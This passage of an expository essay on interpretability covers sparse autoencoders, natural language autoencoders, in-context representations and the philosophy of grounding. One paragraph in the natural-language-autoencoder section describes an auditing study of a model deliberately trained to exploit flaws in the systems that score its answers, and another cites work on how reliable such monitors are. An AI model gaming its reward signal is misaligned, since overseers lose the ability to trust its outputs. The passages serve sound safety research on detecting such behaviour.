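A linear reading can be exact on all the training data and still fail on a new combination. Suppose that, in the training data for our three-feature example, feature 1 occurs with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, but features 1 and 3 never occur together. An encoder could then use the row (1, 0.58) to read feature 1. The inner products of this row with d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 1, 0 and −1. When features 1 and 2 occur together, the result is the exact strength of feature 1. When features 2 and 3 occur together, the result is negative, and ReLU correctly turns it into zero. In the same way, the row (−1, −0.58) reads feature 3 without error on all the training data.

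When features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 2, the activation is (1, −1.73) and both rows return 0. The encoder misses both features, even though it recovered each one perfectly in training and the dictionary's directions are correct. A linear probe for the first feature would fail too, since it could be the same row without the ReLU. The search for the smallest sum correctly returns (2, 0, 2).

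*Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports the same failure in a similar test with three concepts in two dimensions. Even autoencoders trained with the correct codes as targets failed on the held-out pair, while a solver recovered all the concepts. A classifier can also fail on this pair because it relies on signs of the second concept, which always accompanied the first in training.

The larger experiments used between 50 and 10,000 invented concepts, each with a random direction. Usually ten were active at a time, with strengths between 0 and 1. The first concept occurred only with concepts from the first half of the list in training, and only with concepts from the second half in testing. Every concept appeared in training, so only the combinations were new. The task was to tell whether the first concept's strength was above 0.5, so guessing would be right about half the time.

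The researchers first gave the true directions to FISTA, a fast version of the step-by-step search with a sparsity penalty. A classifier trained on the resulting codes was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. They also measured *recovery*, the correlation between the codes and the true strengths, where 1 is perfect. The paper gives the solver's lowest recovery score as 0.95 in one place and 0.83 in another, but both are far above the autoencoders' scores. The activations therefore contained enough information for a method given the true directions to recover the concepts in new combinations.

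### The encoder or the dictionary

An autoencoder's failures could come from its encoder or from the directions it has learned. To separate the two, the researchers kept an autoencoder's learned directions and replaced its encoder with the solver. Recovery hardly changed, staying between about 0.15 and 0.4, and starting the solver from the autoencoder's own code made no real difference. A method that alternated between solving for the codes and adjusting its own dictionary scored about 0.75 to 0.95. The failures therefore came more from the learned directions than from the encoder, because even a good solver can't find the right code with the wrong directions.

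The Top-K autoencoder was an exception when there were 100 concepts. The directions it learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and a solver that used them scored about 0.87. Its encoder seems to have been the weaker part, since only about half of the latents it activated corresponded to active concepts. With 5,000 concepts, the advantage disappeared, and only 3% of the latents the encoder activated were correct.

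More data did not help the autoencoders much. As the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 examples, recovery levelled off at around 0.35 to 0.45 for two types and fell below 0.1 for a third. Recovery for the alternating method rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 with only 1,000 examples. With at most 500 concepts, the method was also more accurate than a linear probe on new combinations, at 92% against 83%. But it failed to learn the directions when there were thousands of concepts, and recovery fell to about 0.3 at 10,000. A language model presumably has far more concepts than that, so replacing autoencoders with this method would not solve the problem at that scale.

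The researchers also tried the alternating method on real activations, using eight standard text-classification datasets. The corrected version of the paper gives these average accuracies:

| What the classifier was trained on | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Autoencoder codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Codes from the alternating method | 92.38% | 95.79% |

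In Gemma, the alternating method beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets and the original activations on six. Its improvements over the original activations are tiny, though, and in Pythia they amount to about 14 more correct answers out of 8,000. The paper's summary that autoencoder codes never beat the original activations is slightly too strong, because the codes were ahead by 0.07 points on one set of news articles, though that lead is well within the margin of error.

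More importantly, none of these datasets leaves a combination of concepts out of training and then tests on it. The paper notes that no public benchmark does this for natural text, so the results show only that the method can run on real models and gives useful codes for ordinary inputs.

### What invented concepts leave out

The synthetic experiments assume that activations are sums of concept directions, which is the point in dispute. The researchers built every activation this way, so they could give the solver the true dictionary. Nobody can do this for a language model, and for some concepts there may be no such dictionary to find. If a model places weekdays on a circle, for example, a list of separate directions is only one way to describe that circle. Real concepts also don't occur independently, and a model can learn to arrange their directions so that common combinations interfere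 less. Experiments with random directions can't show how much this helps, or how much harder it makes rare combinations to read.

Combining ideas in language often takes more than adding them together. In "toy lion", the word "toy" cancels some of what "lion" would otherwise contribute. Even a perfect dictionary of features would need extra features to record which colour goes with which shape.

The experiments show that an autoencoder can decompose new combinations incorrectly even when the activations are sums of reusable features. Badly learned directions, rather than a lack of such features, could therefore explain both the poor results of latent probes on unfamiliar data and the disagreement between seeds.

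If the directions are at fault, a different training target might produce better ones. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They reasoned that an autoencoder trained on single tokens uses many of its latents for particular words and formatting. For example, a latent that seems to detect backtracking may actually respond to the word "wait", and so miss a sentence in which someone finds a route blocked and decides to try another. After they removed such cue words, one of the new autoencoders still detected 66% of the backtracking, while the two token-level ones detected less than 5%.

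That is a large improvement in recognizing a familiar idea expressed in unfamiliar words. In a random sample, 34.8% of this autoencoder's latents represented a stable concept rather than a surface pattern, twice the share in an ordinary autoencoder. But a code for a whole passage can't show what the model represents at a particular word, and it is still made up of features from a fixed set.

### Descriptions in text instead of a list

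English also has a limited vocabulary, but a sentence can state how its parts fit together, including which shape is red. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, which introduces the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). An NLA replaces the sparse code with a few short passages of English that describe the activation.

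An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model under study. The *activation verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt with an activation in place of one word's vector, and writes a description of that activation. The *activation reconstructor* predicts the original activation from this description alone. It consists of the model's layers up to the one the activation came from, followed by a learned linear map with an offset.

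Training has two stages. Copies of the model without this training wrote nonsense when given an activation, because they had never received one as input. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise many pieces of text, imagining what a language model would be tracking at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to write the summary from the text's last activation, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary.

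In the second stage, there are no summaries to copy. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small squared error, and the reconstructor learns to reduce that error further. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its earlier style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as

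1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in three Claude models after the second.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. However, paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a hidden code.

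They also used five tests in which they could tell what an activation should contain, such as facts about a user that the text implies. Scores rose during training in all three models, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the score for descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations rose from 83% to 86%. These tests compare stages of training and don't show that an NLA is better than other methods. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all of them.

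Editing a description can also change what the model does. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse and changed the rhyme to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description of how the model's answers would be scored, and the model gave more odd numbers instead of even ones. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that this result connects the activation to the choice. But they argue that it doesn't show whether the activation holds a belief about rewards, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain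 outputs, because the same edit could affect any of these.

### Sums of activations and missing concepts

The closest test of NLAs on new combinations uses sums of activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) computed "king" − "man" + "woman" from the words' activations and checked whether the verbalizer's description of the result contained "queen". They tested about 30,000 such analogies in four open models. The verbalizers had been trained only on single activations.

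At the position of the word itself, 80 to 87% of the descriptions named the target. The two added words appeared in 27 to 34% and 45 to 78% of descriptions, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. In cases where the third word's own activation never led to the target, the sum still did in 77 to 82% of descriptions, so the verbalizer wasn't merely describing that word and switching to a related one. The smaller models did less well when the activations came from later tokens.

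A sum of this kind is a new input to the verbalizer, but the meaning "queen" is already familiar. If the sum is close to the usual activation for "queen", the verbalizer only has to recognise a familiar activation. For the cake recipe in the form of a judgment, it would have to name both the subject and the form and describe how they fit together. One could test whether it can do this by leaving certain pairs of subjects and forms out of its training, as the synthetic experiments did with pairs of concepts.

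Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide different evidence that a fixed list of features can lack the concept that matters. They studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. AI agents had to find out why the model behaved this way. Agents with an NLA could do so without access to the training data, but a sparse autoencoder trained on similar general text did not reliably help. It had latents for particular habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

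The comparison doesn't prove that the NLA read this idea from the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, which had learned about the supposed flaws from invented documents, so it could have recognised the chocolate and supplied the explanation from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer can in principle make inferences beyond what an activation contains, and that it's impossible to tell which part of the activation led to which words. A latent's code is calculated with a simple formula, which leaves much less room for such additions.

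### Invented detail

NLA descriptions often include false statements about the text. One description of a passage on Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than names or quotations, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred over several tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Removing a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

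Most of the false claims were related to the subject. Such errors could be a particular problem for new combinations, because a verbalizer that fills gaps with details typical of a theme would tend to describe an unusual input as a more ordinary one. For example, a description of our cake recipe might include a plaintiff and a sum in damages that the text never mentions.

Šekrst and Geld explain that successful reconstruction doesn't rule this out, because the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation, and a partly false description can provide that. Denamganaï (2026) tested this on one published NLA in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft from October. The test scored each description by how close the reconstructor's vector was to the real activation. The NLA's own description scored better than descriptions of activations from other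 conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored better than a copy edited to add one false claim only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. The test also treated the NLA's original descriptions as true, although they may have contained mistakes.

Further training can reduce the number of false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), working with Qwen3-8B, added a short final stage in which another language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate about the text, but using these rewards from the start made them vague and full of hedges.

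Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstruction doesn't always mean a more useful description. Early in training, the descriptions got better at revealing when a book was written and the method behind a maths answer. With longer training they got worse at both, even as reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that these facts contribute little to rebuilding the activation, so the verbalizer replaces them with details that contribute more. An extra reward for true claims helps only with claims that can be checked against the text, which excludes most claims about what the model is planning or has assumed.

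## What happens with unknown names and words given new meanings

The cake recipe written as a judgment uses familiar words with their usual meanings. A fixed dictionary of features can describe the new meaning of an unknown name or a redefined word only if the model builds that meaning from familiar features.

### A latent for unfamiliar names

Language models at least represent that an unknown name is unknown. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found latents for this in Gemma 2, using Google's public Gemma Scope autoencoders. They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they left out the rest.

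For each latent, they measured how often it fired on the last token of known names and of unknown names, and took the difference as its score. A latent that fires on 70% of unknown players and 10% of known ones would score 0.6 for players. They then ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types of entity, which favours latents that work for any kind of entity. A latent with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would rank below one that scored 0.6 on all four. The best latents were in the middle layers.

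The top "unknown" latent in Gemma 2 2B fired on an invented player, Wilson Brown, on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", and on the altered titles "20 Angry Men" (a film) and "Turquoise Submarine" (a Beatles song). Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" latents fired more often on these titles and the "known" latents less often, consistent with their labels. This is one of the few tests of a label on inputs that were probably new to the model itself, although some titles may have appeared in its training text.

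Later layers use this information. When the researchers added the "unknown" direction to the activations, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as one about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so these results are weak evidence of what the latents normally do. Better evidence is that the model declined far less often when the researchers altered it so that no layer could write in the "unknown" direction. The direction seems to work by weakening the attention heads that usually carry facts about an entity to the end of the question. The effects were similar but smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

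The latent represents unfamiliarity and leaves out who or what the name refers to. It fires on unfamiliar players, films and songs alike, so it doesn't distinguish a person from a piece of music. Suppose a prompt introduces Wilson Brown as a retired dentist. The label "unknown entity" might still be accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone predict the model's answer to a question about his job. They would have to find "dentist" elsewhere. It might appear in familiar latents on later mentions of his name, or only on the sentence that introduced him, from which an attention head could copy it when needed.

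Such a case would fit the recombination view well, because the person is new but his properties are not. If the prompt introduced two strangers, though, the model would also need to represent which one was the dentist. Testing whether the "unknown" latent switches off once the prompt has supplied some facts would show whether it tracks what the model can currently answer or what the model learned in training. If it does switch off, it should be relabeled to describe what the model can currently answer.

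### Words with several familiar meanings

Words that already have several meanings should be easier for a dictionary than names or redefinitions, because all their meanings occur in ordinary text. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested this on 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The shared word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. In one pair, "space" means outer space in one sentence and the gap between someone's teeth in the other.

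Their measure looks only at the most active latent on the shared word. It counts a pair as correct if the top latent is the same for the same meaning or different for different meanings, so guessing would score 50%. They applied it to public autoencoders for three models:

| Model | Accuracy | Top latent differed, same meaning | Top latent differed, different meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66% | 6% | 38% |
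| Pythia 70M | 51% | 28% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 26% | 30% |

In Gemma, then, a change in the top latent is almost no help in telling whether the meaning has changed. Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders on GPT-2 small. Accuracy rose from 60% to 67% as the number of latents grew from 8 to 64 times the width of the stream, but doubling the number again didn't help. Newer activation functions, designed to give better reconstructions for the same sparsity, did worse than plain ReLU on a combined score for recognising pairs with the same meaning.

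The low scores may be partly due to the measure. In Grindrod's example from *Moby-Dick*, the strongest latent on "growing" represented the word itself, and weaker ones represented the context. If "space" works the same way, the latent for the word could be strongest in both sentences while weaker ones distinguish astronauts from teeth. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top latent may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. They also found that the full codes for two meanings of a word were further apart than the raw activations were. But they compared only pairs with different meanings, and sparse codes might be just as far apart for any two sentences. A fairer test would train one classifier on the full code and another on the activation, and compare how well they tell the meanings apart.

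The top latent is sometimes informative. It promoted words such as "flight" and "gravity" in the sentence about astronauts, and "occupied" and "vacated" in the one about teeth. But someone who read only the top latent's label would usually miss a change of meaning, even though the model had already learned both meanings.

### Words placed on a grid

When a word's meaning is made up in a prompt, the dictionary may have no latent for that meaning. Two early benchmarks, WinoDict (2022) and MAGNIFICo (2023), tested whether models could work with meanings supplied in a prompt, but only by looking at the models' answers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) also looked at the activations in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They wanted to know whether a model would change its representation of "strawberry" after reading that a company had launched a product with that name.

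To study this in a controlled way, they gave 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", random positions on a four-by-four grid instead of new definitions. Then they took a random walk between neighbouring words and gave Llama 3.1 8B the resulting list without mentioning the grid. The model had to predict the next word, which could be any neighbour of the last one. The only relevant fact about "apple" in this task is which words are next to it.

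The researchers averaged the activations for each word over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation. At layer 26 of 32, the plot looked more like the grid as the walk got longer. To measure this, they used the *Dirichlet energy*, which adds up the squared distances between the average activations of neighbouring words. For example, if three words in a row, A, B and C, have activations at 0, 2 and 1 on a line, the energy is 4 + 1 = 5. If the activations move to 0, 1 and 2, matching the order of the words, it falls to 1 + 1 = 2. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations and that this enables it to do the task.

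The old meanings remain in some layers and for some words. When the researchers placed words on a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were still close together in layer 6, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as the ring required. The old structure persisted more strongly for the days of the week. When Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days around a new ring, the usual circle from Monday to Sunday remained in the two directions where the activations varied most, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Given enough context, Llama still predicted the next day on the new ring well, even though the most prominent structure in its activations was not the one the task required.

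### A simpler explanation for the grid

Arditi's March 2026 reply in ICLR Blogposts, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the grid in the activations is a by-product and points out that the model can do the task by copying. An *induction circuit* combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's vector. Induction heads then look for earlier places where the current word occurred and retrieve the word that came next. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" after the next "apple". In a random walk every such prediction is correct, because consecutive words are always neighbours.

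Arditi tested this by switching off attention heads in Llama. The model normally gave about 90% of its probability to valid next words. That fell to about 40% without the top 32 induction heads and to about 30% without the top 32 previous-token heads, but only to about 85% without 32 random heads. The grid disappeared from the activations when the previous-token heads were off. It remained when the induction heads were off, so the model can have the grid in its activations and still do the task badly.

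Previous-token heads could produce the grid simply by mixing each word with its neighbours. Take ten words on a ring, and give each one its own direction of length one, perpendicular to all the others. Over a long walk, each word follows both of its neighbours about equally often, so its average activation becomes

m = own direction + ½ (one neighbour's direction) + ½ (the other neighbour's direction)

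Before mixing, every pair of words had a cosine similarity of 0. After mixing, the similarity was 0.67 for neighbours, 0.17 for words two steps apart, and 0 for all other pairs. The averages reflect the ring, although no step in the calculation used the ring as a whole. Arditi got a clear grid from 16 random vectors in the same way. In Llama itself, activations for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for the two words, which also fits this explanation.

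If Arditi is right, a fixed dictionary might describe these inputs without any new latents. Olah has described heads that turn a feature for X into one for "the previous token was X". A latent for "math" and another for "the previous token was 'plane'" would then describe the activation correctly, and the grid would appear only when someone averaged over many tokens. But this explanation is incomplete, because previous-token heads work from the first few words, while the grid becomes clear only after many. Arditi acknowledges that simple mixing doesn't account for the delay.

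Two other studies from 2026 argue that copying can't be the full explanation. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 27B random walks on a grid of 36 words, followed by a new five-word walk. No four-word run from the new walk had appeared earlier. After a long context, the model still favoured valid neighbours, and including the exact five-word walk earlier in the prompt made almost no difference. Hosseini and colleagues take this as a sign that the model isn't relying on copying alone. But an induction circuit copies one step at a time, and the individual steps of the new walk could have occurred many times before.

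They also measured how sharply the path of activations from one token to the next turned at each token. In the grid task, the path became straighter as the context grew, and this straightening correlated with the scores the model gave to valid neighbours. In tasks where the model had to infer a rule from a few questions and answers, the path straightened only in some parts of the prompt, and the changes didn't correlate with whether the model succeeded. So even if activations are reshaped as the model learns the grid task, this needn't happen when it learns from a prompt in another way.

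In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed stretches of two walks over the same 16 words, one on a grid and one on a ring. When each walk supplied half of the text, both shapes appeared in Llama's activations, in perpendicular directions. The researchers argue that copying would have produced a single blend of the two. Running Arditi's mixing step on both shapes at once would test that claim directly. Another of their results does not fit their argument well. With more context, the ring's score rose from 0.785 to 0.828 on a version of the energy measure where lower means that neighbours are closer together, though the change is smaller than the stated uncertainty.

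Kowalyshyn and colleagues also replaced the final token's activation in a ring walk with the one from a grid walk that ended on the same word. Llama then favoured grid neighbours, including some that the ring walk had never shown next to that word. However, the grid walk could have shown them, and by the late layers the inserted activation presumably already contains most of the model's prediction. Steering gives better evidence. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations moved Llama's preference 45% of the way from ring to grid, while random directions had almost no effect. But steering had much less effect on the neighbours missing from the ring walk. The researchers conclude that Llama uses both copying and some representation of the overall shape, which seems reasonable, though the evidence for copying is stronger.

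### Encoded but hard to use

If the grid were a new meaning for these words, the model should be able to use it for more than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (February 2026) with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. They call a representation *inert* in a given context if a probe could read it but it does not causally affect the model's response.

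Their first test changed only where the walk appeared. When they put it at the start of the model's reply, so that the next word continued it directly, the models reliably predicted a valid neighbour. When they put it in the user's message and asked for the next word, the models struggled, although only an instruction and a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer. The activations for the walk reflected the grid at least as well in the second format, so poorer representations can't explain the drop.

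The other test required a simple inference. After the walk, the prompt contained up to ten examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two rows below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The open models did poorly on most versions. Their best results, about 40%, came on the four-by-four grid, with rules that moved one or two steps down. For one step, picking a neighbour seen in the walk would score 33%. That strategy always fails for two steps, so 40% there suggests that the models could use some of the structure. When Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored above 75%, so difficulty in learning the rule explains only part of the failure. The grid was also weaker in the activations for the examples than in those for the walk, so the models may have partly lost the new arrangement by then.

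They also gave the second test to four closed models that could write out their reasoning before answering: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, and most did better there than the open models, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were nearly perfect when the prompt described the grid explicitly, and they could often tell from a walk alone that the words formed a grid of the right size. So they could learn the rule and often recognise the shape, but they couldn't reliably combine the two. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

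Arditi's explanation fits these failures well, since a by-product of copying need not be useful in another task. Most of the models could do little with the words' new relations to one another, although a holist might say that the words acquired new meanings when those relations changed. The result also limits what a better dictionary could achieve. Even if a latent perfectly tracked a word's place on the grid, researchers could not tell from it whether the model was about to use that information, just as they could not tell from the "Spanish" direction in Sonnet 4.5 whether a swap would change the output.

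These results may not apply to every way of giving a word a new meaning. Arditi's post mentions work by Yona and colleagues (2025) in which examples in a prompt overrode a word's usual meaning, and this affected what the model did.

### Directions that change during a conversation

A direction can stop matching its label partway through a conversation, whereas in the grid experiments the directions stayed fixed and a word's position among them changed. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers, and fitted a probe to tell which answer was factually correct. They measured its performance by a margin, the probe's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one, summed over the questions. If the correct answer to a question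 scores 3 and the wrong one −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, it adds −3, and the probe now labels the wrong answer as the factual one.

Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. After this very short prompt, the margin on new science questions became negative. Perhaps the probe had learned to detect the expected answer, which is normally also the true one. To reduce this problem, they trained a new probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that its direction would mark the true answer in either case.

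The new probe also failed in longer conversations, but only on some questions. In one conversation the model spoke about its own consciousness, and in another it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the subject of the conversation. Gemma's answers also changed, with its accuracy falling from 78% to 0% on the questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. Someone who checked the probe during the conversation using only general questions would have thought it still worked.

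In both conversations, the researchers replayed existing text as though Gemma had written it, but they saw similar changes when they talked to the model directly. In a scripted argument between two language models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the direction switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories that the model had supposedly written on request had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations follow the role the model is playing, which can change without any change in what it knows. They tried only a few conversations. The changes were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and slight in one with 4 billion.

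They warn that autoencoders are vulnerable to the same problem, since people usually interpret them by assuming that each latent keeps its meaning throughout a text. Their experiments used probes, so the results don't show how often latents change in this way. Another possible reading of the results is that the direction's meaning never changed and the label "factual" was wrong from the start. The direction might instead represent "what the current speaker would assert", which would match the truth in ordinary question-answering and differ from it in role play. On this reading, "factual" needs the same kind of correction as "mentions of living rooms", the label for a latent that responded to the English phrase but not the French one. But ordinary questions couldn't have revealed the mistake, because both labels lead to the same predictions there.

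Steering had a similar weakness. The same intervention sometimes had opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation, so a researcher who tested it only at the start could make the model do the reverse of what they intended.

### What a fixed dictionary could do with a new meaning

A place on a grid is a very thin kind of meaning, and a role in a conversation isn't a word's meaning at all. To see what might happen with a real definition, suppose that a prompt stipulates that "blue" means "forbidden", and that a dictionary has one latent for each idea, with directions b and f. When the model later reaches the word "blue", its activation could take several forms:

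| Activation on "blue" | Latents that fire | Where the new meaning is |
|---|---|---|
| f | "forbidden" | In the dictionary, correctly labelled |
| b + f | "blue" and "forbidden" | In the dictionary, next to a label that no longer applies |
| b + n, where n is a direction the dictionary lacks | "blue" | In the reconstruction error |
| b | "blue" | Only on the tokens of the definition, where attention heads can fetch it |

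The weekday experiment supports b + f or b + n, because the old circle stayed in place and the new ring was added to it. Which one depends on whether the dictionary has suitable latents, such as those for the previous token. The answer may also vary by layer, since "apple" and "orange" moved apart only in later layers. In that case, an autoencoder trained on an early layer would show the old meaning and one trained on a late layer would show the new meaning, and both could be accurate for their own layer.

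An experiment with invented words could distinguish these cases. Researchers would define a made-up word, say "tarvit", as a tool for clearing snow off roofs, and use it later in a sentence that gives no clue to its meaning, such as "She left the tarvit by the door". They would give the same word many definitions and the same definition to many words, so that a word's spelling wouldn't predict its meaning. Before running the model, they would write down which latents each definition should activate, perhaps those for tools, snow and roofs for this one. They could then check whether those latents, and any unrelated ones, activated on the later "tarvit".

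Next, they would train three probes to identify the definition, one on the activation, one on the code and one on the reconstruction error. If the probe on the activation succeeded and the one on the code failed, the dictionary would be missing the new meaning. If even a good probe on the activation failed, that token's activation probably wouldn't contain the meaning. They could also block attention to the definition from "tarvit" and every later token. If the model's output then no longer gave the purpose of a tarvit, the model must have been relying on attention to the definition rather than on a meaning stored in the word's own vector.

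The researchers would also need to test which part of the activation the model uses. They could run the model on two definitions of "tarvit" and swap either the latents' part of the activation or the error between the two runs, much as Marks and colleagues edited latents while keeping the error fixed. If the answer to "What is a tarvit for?" changed only when they swapped the error, labels for the active latents would explain very little of what the model did with the word.

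For a redefined word such as "blue", researchers would also compare how strongly the latent for its old meaning fired with and without the definition. This comparison needs a control, such as a prompt that says "green" means "forbidden", because latents for "forbidden" might fire throughout a text that mentions the idea. If so, their firing on "blue" would not show that the model had attached the new meaning to the right word.

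## Whether an account in features would explain understanding

Even if familiar latents accounted for everything a model said about a tarvit, a critic could deny that the model understood the word. Nunes and Antunes (2024) argue in *Machines of Meaning* that nobody can settle whether a model understands without a definition of understanding that provides a test. Whatever researchers think understanding is, they can use features to predict a model's behaviour, and so make progress on the separate question of whether features explain what the model does when it seems to understand.

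Induction circuits show that features can explain a behaviour that involves no understanding. After a second "Michael", these circuits predict "Jordan" by copying the token that followed the first. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that the same procedure works on random tokens. Someone who knew the features for current and previous tokens could predict how the model would continue a repeated random string, although the string contains nothing to understand.

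Othello-GPT, the network trained on lists of Othello moves, appeared to understand the game, but the first linear probes didn't explain how. Researchers withheld every game that began with a particular move, about a quarter of the possible games, and the model still proposed legal moves in them. One move in Othello can flip several discs at once, so memorised games would have been little help. Beckmann and Queloz count this as a form of understanding. The first linear probes, which tested for black and white discs, couldn't have explained the legal moves. But they tested for the wrong features, so their failure doesn't show that there is any understanding that features can't explain.

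### Reference to the world

Bender and Koller (2020) deny that a system can learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells Bender and Koller's best-known thought experiment, in which an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two English speakers on separate islands. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It can write about coconuts without any contact with what "coconut" refers to.

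Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they imagine an octopus that nobody ever detects. Its messages still seem to mean nothing to it. On Bender and Koller's view, a latent that fires on every mention of coconuts is evidence only about patterns in text. To be evidence of anything more, it would have to reflect what speakers were trying to convey, and the model would need to have had some way to test its guesses about that.

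Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how an internal state could refer to anything, leaving aside speakers' intentions. They distinguish five senses of "grounding" and argue that only *referential grounding*, a connection between a representation and the thing it represents, solves this problem. The others, such as links to other words or to sensory representations, only connect representations to one another.

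To refer to something, a feature would need to carry information about it, as smoke does about fire, and training would need to have selected the feature because carrying that information helped the model succeed. The second condition is what allows a feature to be wrong. A neuron whose function is to detect edges is wrong if it fires where there is no edge, but smoke with some other cause than fire isn't wrong, because it was never selected to carry information about fire.

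Text can supply the information because the people who write it live in the world. The main example of selection is fine-tuning a model to be factually accurate, since accuracy depends on how things are. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in restricted domains such as board games. They think images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved.

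Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent does well on the first condition, because it fires on both text about the bridge and photographs of it. To show that it meets the second, researchers would have to track its direction through training and find that the direction persisted because it improved the model's output about the bridge. A dictionary fitted to the finished model doesn't show why a direction persisted. Two features could therefore respond to exactly the same inputs even though, on this account, only one refers to the bridge.

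In a later blog post of the same name, Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that having content doesn't entail understanding. They also suggest that a model's contents may not match human concepts, because its training is so unlike human learning. If so, an English label could fit every excerpt and still misdescribe what the latent represents. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) discusses the philosopher John Searle's stricter requirement that a system must also be aware of understanding. Evidence about when a latent fires and what it changes could not by itself establish this awareness.

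### Inference and use

On another view, the meaning of an expression is its role in inference. Someone who understands "larger" can infer from "A is larger than B" that B is smaller than A. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) cites Piantadosi and Hill (2022) as applying this approach to language models. The approach resembles Grindrod's holism, but inferences have a direction and can connect words that aren't similar.

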